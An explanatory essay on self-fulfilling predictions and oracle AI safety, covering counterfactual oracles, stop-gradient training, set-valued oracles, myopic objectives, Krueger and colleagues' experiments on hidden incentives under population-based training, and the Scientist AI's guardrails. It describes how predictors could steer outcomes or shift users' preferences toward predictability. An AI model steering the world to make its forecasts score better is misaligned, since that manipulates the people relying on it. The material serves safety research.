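For some questions, withholding the answer does harm. For example, a bridge might have a 30 per cent chance of failing this winter if the council does nothing and a 2 per cent chance if the council repairs it. The council repairs the bridge whenever it receives a forecast of at least 10 per cent. If the forecast is erased, the council receives no warning and the chance of failure stays at 30 per cent. The design needs some erased cases because it can score the oracle only in those. Holtman's planning version would deliver every warning, but it would rely on the learned model to predict what happens without one.

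### An answer about a world the reader is not in

The most serious objection to the design is that the answers people do read rest on a false assumption. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, considers the simplest counterfactual question, how likely an event would be if someone deleted the answer. Anyone who reads the answer knows that it wasn't deleted, and knew when asking that it wouldn't be. If the outcome depends on what the reader comes to believe, the answer "describes the wrong world". Heitzig adds that people consult an oracle in order to be influenced by its answer.

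In his example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and investors also read the answer. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each be self-fulfilling, although 0.8 is unstable. With no forecast, the chance of success is 0.4, so a counterfactual oracle reports 0.4. Under Heitzig's reaction function, publishing that report lowers the chance to about 0.31. If the founder kept asking and publishing each new answer, the chance would keep falling towards 0.1.

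How large the error is depends on how people respond. If the reaction function is a straight line with slope α and fixed point p*, a published baseline forecast b misses the true probability by

(1 − α)(p* − b).

The error is 0.5 × 0.1, or five percentage points, in the fuel example, and 0.4 × 0.75b, the 0.3b found earlier, for the fictional companies. If people act the same with or without the forecast, b equals p* and the error disappears, but then there was also no steering to prevent. The design loses the most accuracy on questions where a forecast most changes what people do.

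In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a different counterfactual, in which people still read the answer. Their organization, LawZero, is developing an AI predictor without goals of its own. In training, they would ask the predictor how likely an event would be if its answer were q, for various values of q. In the fuel town, accurate replies would give the line 0.2 + 0.5q, which shows the effect of publishing 0.3. They say that evaluating such questions accurately is an open problem. Most values of q will never be published, so nobody will observe what they would have caused.

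Someone must then choose which forecast to publish, and that choice affects the outcome when several forecasts are self-fulfilling. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) assigns the choice to separate code that follows explicit, audited rules, which may favour the less harmful of two self-fulfilling answers. Heitzig would avoid the choice by having the oracle report a set of probabilities. A counterfactual oracle doesn't face it, because its question has one correct answer however many self-fulfilling forecasts there are. As Armstrong puts it, the definition of that answer contains "no loops", whereas a self-confirming prediction is hard to find without a thorough understanding of how the world reacts.

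When the answer is a warning, the reader may need to know what would happen if nobody read it. Holtman argues that forecasts of future risks ought to be self-negating, because the point of hearing about a danger is to prevent it. It is useful for the council to know that its bridge has a 30 per cent chance of failing if left alone. But no forecast could stay correct once the council had read it, because a forecast below 10 per cent leaves the chance of failure at 30 per cent, and a higher one prompts repairs that reduce it to 2 per cent. The 1954 proof that a self-fulfilling forecast exists doesn't apply because it requires a continuous response, and the council's response jumps at 10 per cent.

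The fuel forecast is useful in the same way to an official deciding whether the town needs an extra delivery, since 0.3 is the risk before anyone reacts to the announcement. A driver who has just heard the forecast on the radio and is deciding whether to fill up tonight needs the risk after people react, which is 0.35. The counterfactual oracle won't report that figure, and announcing it would raise the risk again, to 0.375.

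## Stop-gradient training and self-fulfilling answers

If the forecaster kept correcting its announcement in this way, it would publish 0.3, then 0.35, then 0.375, in ever smaller steps toward the town's fixed point, 0.4. Stop-gradient training leads a forecaster to this answer without hiding any forecasts from the public. The forecaster learns from the outcomes that follow its published forecasts, but each update treats those outcomes as if the forecasts had not affected them.

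### The term that the update drops

Every strictly proper score for a yes-or-no event has an expected value of the form

S(p, q) = G(p) + g(p)(q − p),

where p is the report, q is the true probability, and G and its slope g are as before. When people react to the forecast, q becomes f(p). The product rule then gives a slope of g(p) + g′(p)(f(p) − p) + g(p)(f′(p) − 1). The two copies of g(p) cancel, which leaves

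g′(p)(f(p) − p) + g(p)f′(p).

The term g′(p)(f(p) − p) is the gain from moving the report towards the current probability. The term g(p)f′(p) runs through the outcome, and is the gain from moving the probability itself. A stop-gradient on f(p) uses the current value of f(p) but treats it as a constant when computing the slope, so g(p)f′(p) disappears. With a step size α, the update is

new p = p + α · g′(p)(f(p) − p).

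In a forum post on oracles trained this way, Treutlein and Hudson point out that this update is zero at every fixed point and, as long as g′ is not zero, only at fixed points.

For squared error in the fuel town, the expected loss has a constant slope of 0.10, so the learner settles at 0. Dropping the outcome term, 0.5 − p, leaves a slope of p − 0.4, and the learner settles at 0.4 instead. Starting from 0 with a step size of 0.1, it moves to 0.04, then 0.076, and comes within 0.01 of 0.4 after 36 steps.

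Ordinary supervised learning already has an implicit stop-gradient. The learner receives each outcome as a recorded 0 or 1, and the training software can't differentiate through the drivers who produced it. After a week with a shortage, a gradient step on squared error raises the forecast by 2α(1 − p). After a week without one, it lowers the forecast by 2αp. The average change is 2α(f(p) − p), which is the stop-gradient update. A designer has to add the stop-gradient explicitly only if the training program contains a differentiable model of how people react.

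Other algorithms restore the missing term without changing the score. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of policy gradients, a reinforcement-learning method in which the learner varies its output and shifts towards whatever scored well. In the fuel town, lower forecasts score better on average, so this learner's forecasts drift down to 0. A learner that estimates the average score of each possible forecast and picks the best one also ends at 0. Like an outer loop, these algorithms respond to the incentive that stop-gradient training ignores, so the protection depends on the update rule.

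### Why the resting points are self-fulfilling

Treutlein and Hudson describe the points where such training settles as the equilibria of a game between two parts of an oracle. One part chooses the report p that scores best given a belief q. The other chooses q to match f(p), the probability that results from reporting p. Under a strictly proper score, the best report is always q, so equilibrium requires p = f(p). In the fuel town example, this gives p = 0.4. But if the reporting part moves first and accounts for the other's response, its report also determines the probability it is scored against, and it picks 0.

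Repeated retraining, when it converges, reaches the same kind of answer. The forecaster publishes a forecast p, collects outcomes, and then publishes the forecast that best fits them. With enough data, the new forecast is f(p). If f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, a forecaster that starts at 0 moves to 0.2, 0.3, 0.35 and so on, halving its distance from 0.4 each time. Retraining converges from any starting point if any change in the forecast changes f by at most a fixed fraction, less than 1, of that amount. Small gradient steps converge under a weaker condition. Near a fixed point, they only need the slope of f to be below 1, and it can be arbitrarily negative. For example, suppose drivers avoid a road when they expect a jam, so that f(p) = 1 − p. Full retraining that starts at 0.3 alternates between 0.3 and 0.7 forever, while small steps settle at 0.5.

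Oesterheld and colleagues also consider forecasters that learn online, one outcome at a time, and judge them by regret, which is how much worse they score than a comparison forecaster. The comparison forecaster knows what probability the published forecast has created each time and reports that probability, and its own report doesn't affect the outcome. Under mild continuity conditions, average regret shrinks to zero if and only if the average gap between the published forecast p and the probability it creates, f(p), also shrinks to zero. The forecasts don't have to converge and may move between several fixed points.

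This result depends on the choice of comparison. Jagadeesan and co-workers, in work that Oesterheld and colleagues discuss, let the comparison forecaster's reports have their own effects on the world. By that standard, a constant forecast of 0.4 accumulates a regret of 0.04 a week, because a constant forecast of 0 would have had an expected error of 0.20 instead of 0.24. A forecaster with no regret by this standard has learned to steer outcomes. The same happens if the comparison forecaster knows the outcomes in advance and always gets a perfect score, since minimizing regret then means minimizing one's own error.

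#### Many small traders

Prediction markets reduce steering in a different way. In Oesterheld and colleagues' model, each trader i submits a forecast pᵢ and has a weight wᵢ, roughly the trader's share of the capital in the market. The public sees only the weighted average p̂. Traders know the reaction function and try to maximize their own scores, including any gain from moving the market. In equilibrium, each trader's error satisfies

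|f(p̂) − pᵢ| ≤ wᵢ · |f′(p̂) · g(pᵢ) / g′(pᵢ)|.

This is the earlier formula for a single forecaster's inaccuracy, multiplied by the trader's weight. For equally large traders in the fuel town, it gives these forecasts:

| Number of traders | Market forecast | Shortage rate that follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.389 | 0.394 |
| 100 | 0.399 | 0.399 |

A small trader still gains from steering the outcome, but moves it so little that accuracy matters far more. A dominant trader, however, can make the market forecast inaccurate. If one trader holds 90 per cent of the weight and many tiny ones share the rest, the large trader reports 0 and the market forecast is about 2 per cent. The true risk is then about 21 per cent, which is what each small trader reports. Someone who wanted to know the true risk could read the small traders' forecasts instead of the market's,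 but if everybody did that, drivers would no longer be responding to the market forecast.

### When training settles down

Perdomo and colleagues proved in 2020 that repeated retraining converges for general models as well as single forecasts, if three numbers stand in the right relation. The sensitivity ε limits how far the data shift when the model's parameters change by one unit. The smoothness β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. The strong convexity γ is the least amount by which the loss curves upward. If

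ρ = εβ/γ < 1,

there is a single stable model, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most ρ. For squared error in the fuel town, ε is 0.5 and both β and γ are 2, so ρ is 0.5, which matches the halving. Later work extended the result to stochastic gradient descent, which updates on individual outcomes.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that retraining loses its guarantee if any of the three assumptions fails. Stable models still exist above ρ = 1 if the data respond smoothly, but finding one can be very hard. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), by Gabriele Farina and Juan Carlos Perdomo, cites a proof by Anagnostides and co-workers that the problem is PPAD-hard. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but have no known method that is fast in every case. The difficulty arises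 in models with many parameters. For a single probability with a known, continuous reaction function, a fixed point is easy to find by repeatedly halving the search interval.

Feedback is weaker when people's reactions account for only part of the data. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026), by Jaewook Lee and Tijana Zrnic, mixes the reacting data with a share α of data that the model cannot affect, which multiplies ρ by 1 − α. If half of the fuel forecaster's records came from towns that never heard its forecasts, each round would cut the distance to the stable point by three quarters instead of half. But the unaffected data can change independently of the model, and large changes move the stable point between rounds.

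#### Stability without assumptions about people

In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (February 2026), Farina and Perdomo removed the assumptions about how people react by looking for a stable mixture of models instead of a single stable model. The designer keeps every model the learner produced and picks one at random for each prediction. A mixture is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data the mixture generates. The paper proves that, in expectation, such a mixture falls short of stability by at most the learner's average regret against the best single model in hindsight.

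For squared error on a single probability, one version of their bound is (1 + ln T)/T after T outcomes, which is about 0.095 after a year of weekly forecasts and 0.014 after ten years. The learner in this case reports the average of all past outcomes.

The proof works because regret guarantees hold even against an opponent who sees each model before choosing the data. People who react to a forecast are no harder to handle than such an opponent, however abruptly they respond. Abrupt responses are common when an institution acts on a cut-off. Farina and Perdomo cite public schools in Wisconsin, which offer help to students whose predicted score falls below a threshold, and students' chances of graduating jump at that threshold.

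The council with the unsafe bridge also acts on a cut-off, making repairs only when the forecast is above 10 per cent, so retraining alternates between forecasts of 30 and 2 per cent and never settles. If the forecaster instead reports the average of past outcomes over many winters (or over many similar bridges), the forecast hovers around 10 per cent, because failures become more common when the average is below the cut-off and repairs bring it down when it is above. The council then makes repairs in about five winters out of seven, and the bridge fails in about one winter in ten.

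No single fixed forecast would fit this record better than 10 per cent, so the mixture is stable. Yet the forecast is wrong every winter, because the risk is always either 2 or 30 per cent. Oesterheld and colleagues' regret standard would count this as a failure, since their comparison forecaster is given the risk that applies each winter. Farina and Perdomo need no assumptions about people because they compare the learner only with a single unchanging model. Their result shows that retraining need not diverge, but it gives a person who reads one forecast a weaker guarantee than a fixed point would.

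The result also covers several forecasters that influence the same data. Earlier guarantees required the square root of the sum of their squared ρ values to be below 1, a condition that four forecasters with ρ = 0.5 fail. Farina and Perdomo's result requires only that each forecaster have low regret on its own data. But their method may deploy many models before reaching a stable mixture, and every deployment affects real people. In a September 2026 paper, they reduce the number of deployments.

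### What decides between several fixed points

A forecaster trained with stop-gradients doesn't seek the fixed point with the best score, but it can still cause great harm by honestly correcting its forecasts. In a more nervous town, the chance of a shortage after a forecast of p might be f(p) = 0.5 + 0.5p. A first forecast of 0.6 raises the chance to 0.8, a corrected forecast of 0.8 raises it to 0.9, and the corrections continue until the forecaster predicts a shortage with certainty and is right. Treutlein and Hudson accept that searching for a fixed point can lead to such bad outcomes. They consider it safest to ask oracles only about things that the answers can't influence. Among oracles that do influence the world, they prefer those with a stop-gradient, because these report what they believe and don't choose between fixed points in pursuit of a goal.

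When several fixed points exist, the starting point usually determines which one the forecaster reaches. In the newspaper's bank-run example, the self-fulfilling forecasts are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, where the reaction function has slopes of 0.4, 1.225 and 0.64 respectively. Only the middle slope is above 1, so small errors grow around 0.6 and shrink around the other two. A forecaster that starts at 0.59 drifts down to 0.1, and the bank probably survives, while one that starts at 0.61 drifts up to 0.9, and the bank probably fails. A designer who knew the reaction function could choose a safe starting point, or use the forecaster only for questions with one acceptable fixed point.

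Chance can affect the final answer as much as the starting point does. The "deluded" oracle in Armstrong's simulation averaged past outcomes and ended at 4 in some runs and −5 in others. The −5 was the lowest answer the oracle could give, not a fixed point. A forecaster of probabilities can't get stuck this way, because its answers and the frequencies it learns from both lie between 0 and 1.

*Predictors as Agents*, an online essay, originally argued that a sufficiently powerful predictor would choose the fixed point (a prediction that stays accurate after people react to it) on which it scores best. In its example, Bob asks a predictor about Alice, a colleague in his laboratory. If it predicts that she will denounce him, he spreads rumours about her, and she denounces him. If it predicts that she will support him, he makes peace with her, and she supports him. The author expected the predictor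 to choose whichever outcome was easier to predict, but later withdrew the argument.

The retraction rests on a calculation. Suppose the predictor produces story A 70 per cent of the time and story B 30 per cent of the time, and each prediction comes true. The training data then contain A and B in the same proportions. If B is easier to predict, the predictor will describe it more accurately when it predicts B, but nothing in training makes it predict B more often. The author still expects simpler fixed points to receive more weight, because learning methods tend to find simple patterns first. This bias towards regularity would come from the learning method, since training would still not reward the predictor for making the world regular.

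The stop-gradient also increases expected error, by 0.04 in the original fuel town. Farina and Perdomo note that a stable model can have the highest possible loss. This happens when people follow a forecast closely, for example if f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p. The only fixed point is 0.5, with an expected error of 0.25, while forecasts of 0 and 1 both have an error of 0.10. The reader is still better informed by the honest forecast of 0.5.

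### Drift towards regular behaviour

People and a predictor can make each other more regular even when every update drops the steering term. Take the viewer who opens cookery videos half the time. Suppose the service puts the kind of video it expects her to choose at the top of her screen. On three visits out of ten she takes the suggestion without thinking, and on the rest she follows her own taste. If the service expects cookery, she now opens cookery videos on 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 65 per cent of visits.

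If what she watches each month becomes her taste the next month, the share rises to about 76 per cent, then 83 per cent, and reaches 94 per cent in the sixth month. The average error of an honest forecast falls from 0.25 to about 0.055, nearly as much as if a recommender had deliberately made her a habitual cookery watcher. But here the predictor only learned how often she opens cookery videos and updated its forecast as she changed, and she changed because she tends to follow suggestions.

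How far the drift goes depends on the person. If her taste is always half her original taste and half last month's viewing, the share levels off at about 73 per cent. If she gets bored, it may fall again. A predictor that learns to anticipate the drift could also speed it up, by predicting from the start that she will watch cookery regularly and showing her suggestions to match.

Farina and Perdomo's result extends to cases like this, in which the data depend on the whole history of past models. Their example is music services whose playlists shape listeners' tastes over time. A low-regret learner's predictions will fit the overall record about as well as any single model could. The guarantee does not constrain what listeners come to like, so it holds even if everyone ends up playing the same few songs.

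### Reporting a set instead of a number

Heitzig proposes an oracle that reports a set of probabilities, determined by a rule fixed in advance so that the oracle has no choice between self-fulfilling answers. The simplest rule would require the true probability to lie in the set after the oracle has announced that set. But in his startup example, a set containing only 0.1 and a set containing only 0.9 both meet this requirement, so the oracle would still have to choose between them. The range from 0 to 1 always meets it, but gives no information.

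Heitzig therefore asks for more. A reader who receives a set C may narrow it down to some smaller set C′ and act on that. Writing f(C′) for the probability that results, he requires

C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }.

The set C must contain exactly the probabilities that some narrower reading of it would bring about. The empty set counts as one of these readings and stands for no answer, so C always contains the probability without a forecast. Enlarging a set can only add possible readings, so the Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that a smallest suitable set exists, and the oracle reports that set.

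#### The startup, step by step

Without an answer, the startup's chance of success is 0.4. For a single forecast p, the chance becomes

g(p) = p − (p − 0.1)(p − 0.8)(p − 0.9)(75p + 25)/36,

where g now stands for the reaction to a single number. This curve has its fixed points at 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. When the oracle reports a wider set, the founder reacts to its midpoint m, but the uncertainty also pulls the outcome back towards 0.4. If w is the distance between the lowest and highest values in the set, the chance of success is

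(1 − 0.6w) · g(m) + 0.6w · 0.4.

The oracle builds its answer from below.

1. It starts with the empty set, which leads to 0.4.
2. If the founder acts on 0.4, the chance falls to 0.308, so the set becomes 0.4 and 0.308.
3. Acting on 0.308 alone leads to 0.227, and acting on both values together leads to 0.273. The set now has four members.
4. These four values have 16 subsets, counting the empty one, and the oracle adds the reaction to each. It repeats this until nothing new appears.

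The finished set fills the range from 0.10 to about 0.26, with isolated points above that, up to 0.4. It never gets near the two higher fixed points. If every value in a set lies between 0.1 and 0.4, then so does its midpoint, and g turns that midpoint into a number between 0.1 and about 0.31. Averaging this number with 0.4 can't produce anything above 0.4. The process starts at 0.4, below the unstable fixed point at 0.8, so it can never reach 0.9, even though a forecast of 0.9 would also come true.

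Heitzig's even-handed variant starts from the no-answer value, 0.4, and all the single self-fulfilling forecasts, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. It then adds reactions in the same way and ends with the range from 0.10 to 0.90. Both rules leave the oracle nothing to decide, but someone has to choose between them beforehand, which Heitzig calls a real modelling decision. The smallest set also depends heavily on what happens without an answer. If people reacted to a range no more strongly than to the values in it, a no-answer probability of 0.79 would give an interval from 0.1 to 0.79, while 0.81 would give one from 0.81 to 0.9.

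#### What the set costs

The even-handed answer is that the founder's chance of success is between 10 and 90 per cent. By Heitzig's formula, her actual chance after hearing this is about 41 per cent. The oracle can calculate that figure, but announcing it would change the chance again. The answer is correct and doesn't favour any self-fulfilling forecast, but a founder deciding whether to quit her job learns very little from it.

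The drawback is smaller when there is only one fixed point. Heitzig proves that if the oracle may report only intervals, and people respond to a range in a moderate and steadily increasing way, the smallest interval runs from the probability if no answer is given to the fixed point that repeated corrections would reach. In the fuel town, it runs from 0.3, the counterfactual oracle's answer, to 0.4, the answer that stop-gradient training reaches. After the announcement, the true risk is between 0.35 and 0.4.

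To compute any of these sets, the oracle must predict how people would react to answers it has never given. Heitzig proposes to train a neural network to predict those reactions and to have a separate, fixed program search for the set. If no gradient runs back through the search, which is another stop-gradient, the network would be trained only for accuracy. But it would be short of evidence, because only the published answer ever produces an outcome. For example, an oracle that always told founders "10 to 90 per cent" would get data on their reactions to that answer but not to 0.8. Heitzig lists this problem among his open questions.

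Small errors in estimating such reactions can change the answer substantially. Between 0.8 and 0.9, Heitzig's reaction curve is less than half a percentage point above the diagonal. If the network's estimates there were half a point too low, its calculations would miss both higher fixed points, and the even-handed answer would contain nothing above 0.4. The oracle could check its estimates by announcing 0.85 to some founders and recording what happened, but that would mean experimenting on their companies.

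## Myopic objectives and training that ignores consequences

A stop-gradient addresses a forecast's effect on the outcome used to score it, but forecasts and recommendations can also change later outcomes. For example, a recommender that turns a casual viewer into a habitual watcher of cooking videos gains little on the day it shows the first one and benefits mostly from lower prediction error over the following months. A myopic objective counts only the current step's loss, so it gives the learner no credit for that later reduction in error.

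Let ℓₜ be the loss at step t. A learner trained for the long run minimizes

ℓₜ + γℓₜ₊₁ + γ²ℓₜ₊₂ + …,

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later steps. Setting γ to 0 leaves only ℓₜ. Suppose that pushing cookery videos at a viewer raises the recommender's error by 0.02 this month, because she isn't interested yet, and lowers it by 0.01 in each of the next eleven months. At γ = 0.9, the later savings are worth about 0.06, so the push pays. At γ = 0, it is simply a loss of 0.02.

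The incentive is still present in Krueger and colleagues' sense, because the push would lower the recommender's error over the year. Setting γ to 0 only hides the incentive from the learner. A manager comparing two recommenders in December would still prefer the one that had pushed.

Myopia also doesn't remove the incentive to influence outcomes within a step. In the fuel town, drivers react before the week is over, so a forecaster that minimizes only this week's expected error still reports 0. Preventing this requires a stop-gradient or hidden answers in addition to myopia.

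### What counts as one step

Hudson and Treutlein call an oracle myopic if it considers each prediction in isolation. A non-myopic oracle that maximizes its total accuracy over all its predictions does best with a rapid stream of easy questions. One that minimizes its total error does best if people stop asking questions. Either oracle could gain by answering one question badly if the bad answer changed what people asked later. A counterfactual oracle with either objective could gain in the same way, because people usually read its answers.

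A single prediction can still cover a long time. An oracle that forecasts a share price a year ahead may answer hundreds of other questions in the meantime, and some of those answers could help the forecast come true. Hudson and Treutlein distinguish an oracle that maximizes its expected accuracy when it answers from one that maximizes its accuracy in hindsight. Only the second has a reason to use later answers to make its forecast come true, but both perform equally well on training data that offer no opportunity to do so. Shorter steps would leave less time for interference but limit the oracle to events that resolve within a step, and Hudson and Treutlein are not optimistic about this as a route to safe predictions.

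A language model can be myopic in one respect and not in another. In basic training, it predicts each next word of a text that someone has already written. It can reuse its internal calculations at one word when it reaches later ones, so training rewards calculations that help only with later words. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* gives the example of a model that reads "The Eiffel Tower" and immediately retrieves facts such as the tower's location, although the next word is almost certainly "is". The model can prepare for later words in this way, but it cannot steer the text, because its predictions don't change what is written. When a developer instead scores whole answers that the model has composed itself, its early words affect what comes later, and training rewards it for choosing early words that lead to a higher-scoring answer.

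### Two tests with a hidden reward

Krueger and colleagues tested whether learners that are supposed to be myopic really are. A complex learner may ignore an incentive simply because it hasn't learned how to exploit it, so they made their two tests simple enough that a learner would almost certainly exploit any incentive its training revealed.

In the prediction test, the learner predicts two numbers at every step. Both vary randomly around 0, so the best honest prediction for each is 0. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other is exactly 0 at the next step. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, honest predictions have a total expected squared error of 2 per step. A learner that always predicts just over 0.5 for the first number lowers this total to about 1.25, because each overprediction adds about 0.25 to the current error and removes an expected error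 of 1 at the next step. A myopic learner minimizes only the current error, so it should keep predicting 0.

The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move. Its reward depends on what it did last time and what it does now.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more on the current step but lowers the reward on the next step by a full point. Constant defection therefore earns −½ per step, while constant cooperation earns 0. Cooperation counts as failing the test, because a learner with γ = 0 should have no reason to give up reward now for more on the next step.

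Ordinary training passed both tests almost every time. It used gradient descent on the squared error for the prediction test and REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, with γ = 0 for the game.

### How selection brings the future back

Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training. It runs many learners side by side, each in its own copy of the environment. Every T steps, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth, and makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate. The copies include the learners' parameters, so the outer loop selects directly for behaviour.

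With large populations, learners often failed both tests, although the loss and reward formulas were unchanged. Failures were more common when the intervals were short and selection therefore happened more often. They were also more common in larger populations, which are more likely to contain a few learners that happen to cooperate a lot and score well as a result.

This is partly because an interval covers several steps. A learner that cooperates on the second-to-last step starts the last one with an extra point, and in these experiments the last step determined which learners survived. But population-based training produced failures even when T was 1 and selection was based on one step at a time.

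Krueger and colleagues explain this with an example of five learners that all cooperate and score 0. If one switches to defecting, it scores ½, and selection copies it over another learner. On the next step, the copy scores ½ because the learner it replaced had cooperated. The original defector scores −½ because it had defected on the previous step, and selection replaces it with a copy of the newer defector. If the example continues, both defectors score −½ next while the three cooperators still score 0, so selection begins to copy cooperators over defectors. On any given step, each learner would score more by defecting than by cooperating. But selection compares learners whose previous moves differed, and those that cooperate now have usually cooperated before.

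Two control experiments distinguished between these explanations. In one, REINFORCE replaced population-based training as the outer loop and maximized the total reward over the last T steps. Cooperation appeared only when T was greater than 1, as expected if the longer time span were the cause.

The other experiment had no outer loop. It used Q-learning, which keeps a running average of the reward from each action and usually chooses the action with the higher average. The learner chose at random one time in ten, and γ was 0. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. In a larger set of 30 runs that included these five, ten failed, and failures persisted when Krueger and colleagues extended runs from 3,000 to 50,000 steps. The learner failed only when it started with one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and with its previous move set to cooperation;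 otherwise it always ended up defecting.

The failure comes from how the averages form. While the learner is mostly cooperating, an occasional random defection earns ½, which raises the average for defecting. Once that average exceeds the one for cooperating, the learner defects several times in a row. Every defection after the first earns −½, so the average for defecting falls again and the learner goes back to cooperating. In the failed runs, both averages stayed near −0.07.

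Under the table of rewards, a learner that cooperates 85 per cent of the time earns about −0.075 per step, while one that defects except for random moves earns about −0.475. A researcher who ran the experiment 30 times and kept the learner with the highest average reward would have picked one that failed the test. Setting γ to 0 is meant to make the learner ignore future rewards, but whether it does depends on the algorithm and on any process that selects among its results.

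### Swapping environments

Krueger and colleagues' remedy is context swapping, in which N learners share N copies of the environment and each learner moves to the next copy after every step. If N is larger than the interval T, no learner returns to a copy before the next round of selection. A learner that cooperates still loses half a point, but the next learner to arrive gets the full point that follows. This puts the cooperator at a disadvantage, because selection depends on doing better than rivals.

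Swapping brought failures in both tests down to nearly the level of ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten with T = 1, where learners still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. Swapping also kept learners from cooperating most of the time in every Q-learning run, because a learner's current move was no longer correlated with the previous move in its environment.

The method requires copies of the environment that are alike and don't affect one another. A simulation can provide them easily. A video service could rotate its recommenders among groups of viewers, but viewers in different groups talk to each other, and a recommender needs a viewer's history to make useful recommendations. Swapping also doesn't remove the incentive to influence outcomes within the same step. If fuel forecasters rotated among towns every week, each would still gain by reporting 0, because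 the calmer town would lower the forecaster's score for that week.

### A simulated news service

The news experiment by Krueger and colleagues has ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step, one reader arrives, and the recommender, a small neural network, predicts which type of article the reader will click and puts that type at the top of the page. Readers of the same type then become more or less likely to visit again, in proportion to their interest in the top article, and their interest in that type of article rises. The recommender can therefore affect both who its readers are and what they like.

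Krueger and colleagues compared 20 recommenders under population-based training with 20 trained separately, in 20 trials with matching random seeds. Population-based training selected recommenders by accuracy every ten steps, which made them learn faster and reach higher accuracy. It also made the mix of readers and their interests change faster, and made the interests change more overall. After a few hundred steps, a single type of reader typically made up almost the whole audience.

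The simulation's rules guarantee that every recommender shifts its audience, with or without selection. A more accurate recommender might also cause a larger shift just by showing people what they like. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared recommenders with and without selection at equal accuracy. The selected recommenders had caused larger shifts than the others at accuracies above 60 per cent, but smaller shifts below that. They conclude that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive that selection reveals. The smaller shifts at low accuracy may be partly because the selected recommenders improved faster, and so had less time to change their audience before they passed 60 per cent.

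The results held up under different settings only when the audience began as a fairly even mix and its makeup changed faster than individual interests did. The experiment's rules were also crude, so it supports only the conclusion that adding an outer loop that selects for accuracy can increase the shift a recommender causes, even if the recommender's own objective stays the same.

Context swapping made no significant difference to the shifts under population-based training, and without selection it mainly hindered learning. This was despite meeting the condition under which swapping had worked in the tests: with 20 recommenders and an interval of ten steps, no recommender returned to an audience before selection. Krueger and colleagues point out that the 20 audiences start out identical and then grow apart, so a recommender that has learned to serve one may be wrong for the next. In the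 game, every environment stays the same apart from one remembered move. A real news service is more like the simulation, where swapping is weakest.

### Training on a fixed record

Context swapping is meant to make an outer loop harmless. Bengio and colleagues would instead forbid any outer loop that responds to what happens after deployment. Under their rule, no part of training may reward, penalize, rank or select a predictor because of the real, predicted or desired effects of using its answers.

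The Scientist AI predictor learns from a dataset Dₙ that stays fixed throughout training. Its target is the Bayesian posterior Pₙ, the probabilities that result from updating a broad prior on that dataset. The training objective J measures how far a predictor is from this target and is zero only when the two agree on every question. Developers may choose among checkpoints (saved versions of the partly trained model) using only measures computed from Dₙ. This rules out the selection method in the earlier example, where the team kept whichever fuel forecaster had the lowest error over the past year.

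A predictor's outputs during such a run cannot alter the records that determine its loss, so the design removes the incentive to steer within the run. Setting γ = 0 hides the incentive without removing it.

The predictor must still be able to forecast the effects of people reading its answers. Bengio and colleagues have it treat each published answer as an intervention rather than as evidence. They write this as do(Q̃ = q), where Q̃ is the published answer and q is its value. If an official publishes an 80 per cent chance of a fuel shortage, a listener may infer that the official knows about a broken pipeline. If someone had picked the figure at random, the listener would learn nothing about pipelines but could still expect queues at the pumps. The predictor treats its own published answers like the random figure, so they change its forecasts of later events but not its beliefs about earlier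 ones.

When the predictor works through such effects in training, a stop-gradient keeps any learning signal from flowing back through the published answer. Bengio and colleagues suggest one objective that would do something similar for its beliefs:

J = J_past(Q_past; Dₙ) + J_future(Q_future; sg(Q_past)).

Q_past stands for the predictor's beliefs about the causes that explain the dataset, Q_future for its forecasts, and sg for a stop-gradient, which lets the forecasts use those beliefs but prevents forecast errors from changing them. The forecasts include the "what if the answer were q?" replies described earlier. Separate code uses those replies to choose the answer to publish.

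#### A symmetry condition

A designer could follow this rule and still accidentally introduce a preference for certain outcomes. Bengio and colleagues therefore add a mathematical condition called consequence-invariance. It requires a predictor's loss to stay the same under any relabelling of future events that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails for every fair coin not yet tossed. An objective that rewarded a predictor for bringing about heads would break this condition, because the swap would move the reward to tails.

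In one example, a marker on a number line moves one step left or right at a time. The predictor publishes the probability of a step to the right, and the marker follows that probability as long as it lies between ¼ and ¾. Every forecast in this range is self-fulfilling, so the predictor could steer the marker anywhere on the line. Applied to a swap of left and right, the condition requires the predictor to push right at position −3 exactly as hard as it pushes left at position 3, or to push left at −3 exactly as hard as it pushes right at 3. The predictor therefore cannot steer the marker to position 5 from both sides, because that would require pushing right at both −3 and 3.

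Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the predictor could still steer the marker to 0, a point that the left-right swap leaves unchanged. The same symmetry allows the predictor to forecast a ¾ chance of a rightward move everywhere to the right of 0 and a ¼ chance everywhere to the left. The marker then tends to move away from the centre, and its moves are easier to predict, with an expected squared error of 0.1875 instead of 0.25. Other symmetries might rule this out, but left-right symmetry alone doesn't prevent steering toward predictability. The main protection against such steering in this design is the fixed dataset, because the predictor can't reduce its loss by making the marker's later moves regular if the loss never depends on them.

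### The bound on dangerous predictors

Training could still produce a dangerous predictor by chance. To limit that risk, Bengio and colleagues place a guardrail around the predictor, which withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would make a specified harmful event H too much more likely. They then prove that at every step t of training,

Pr(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

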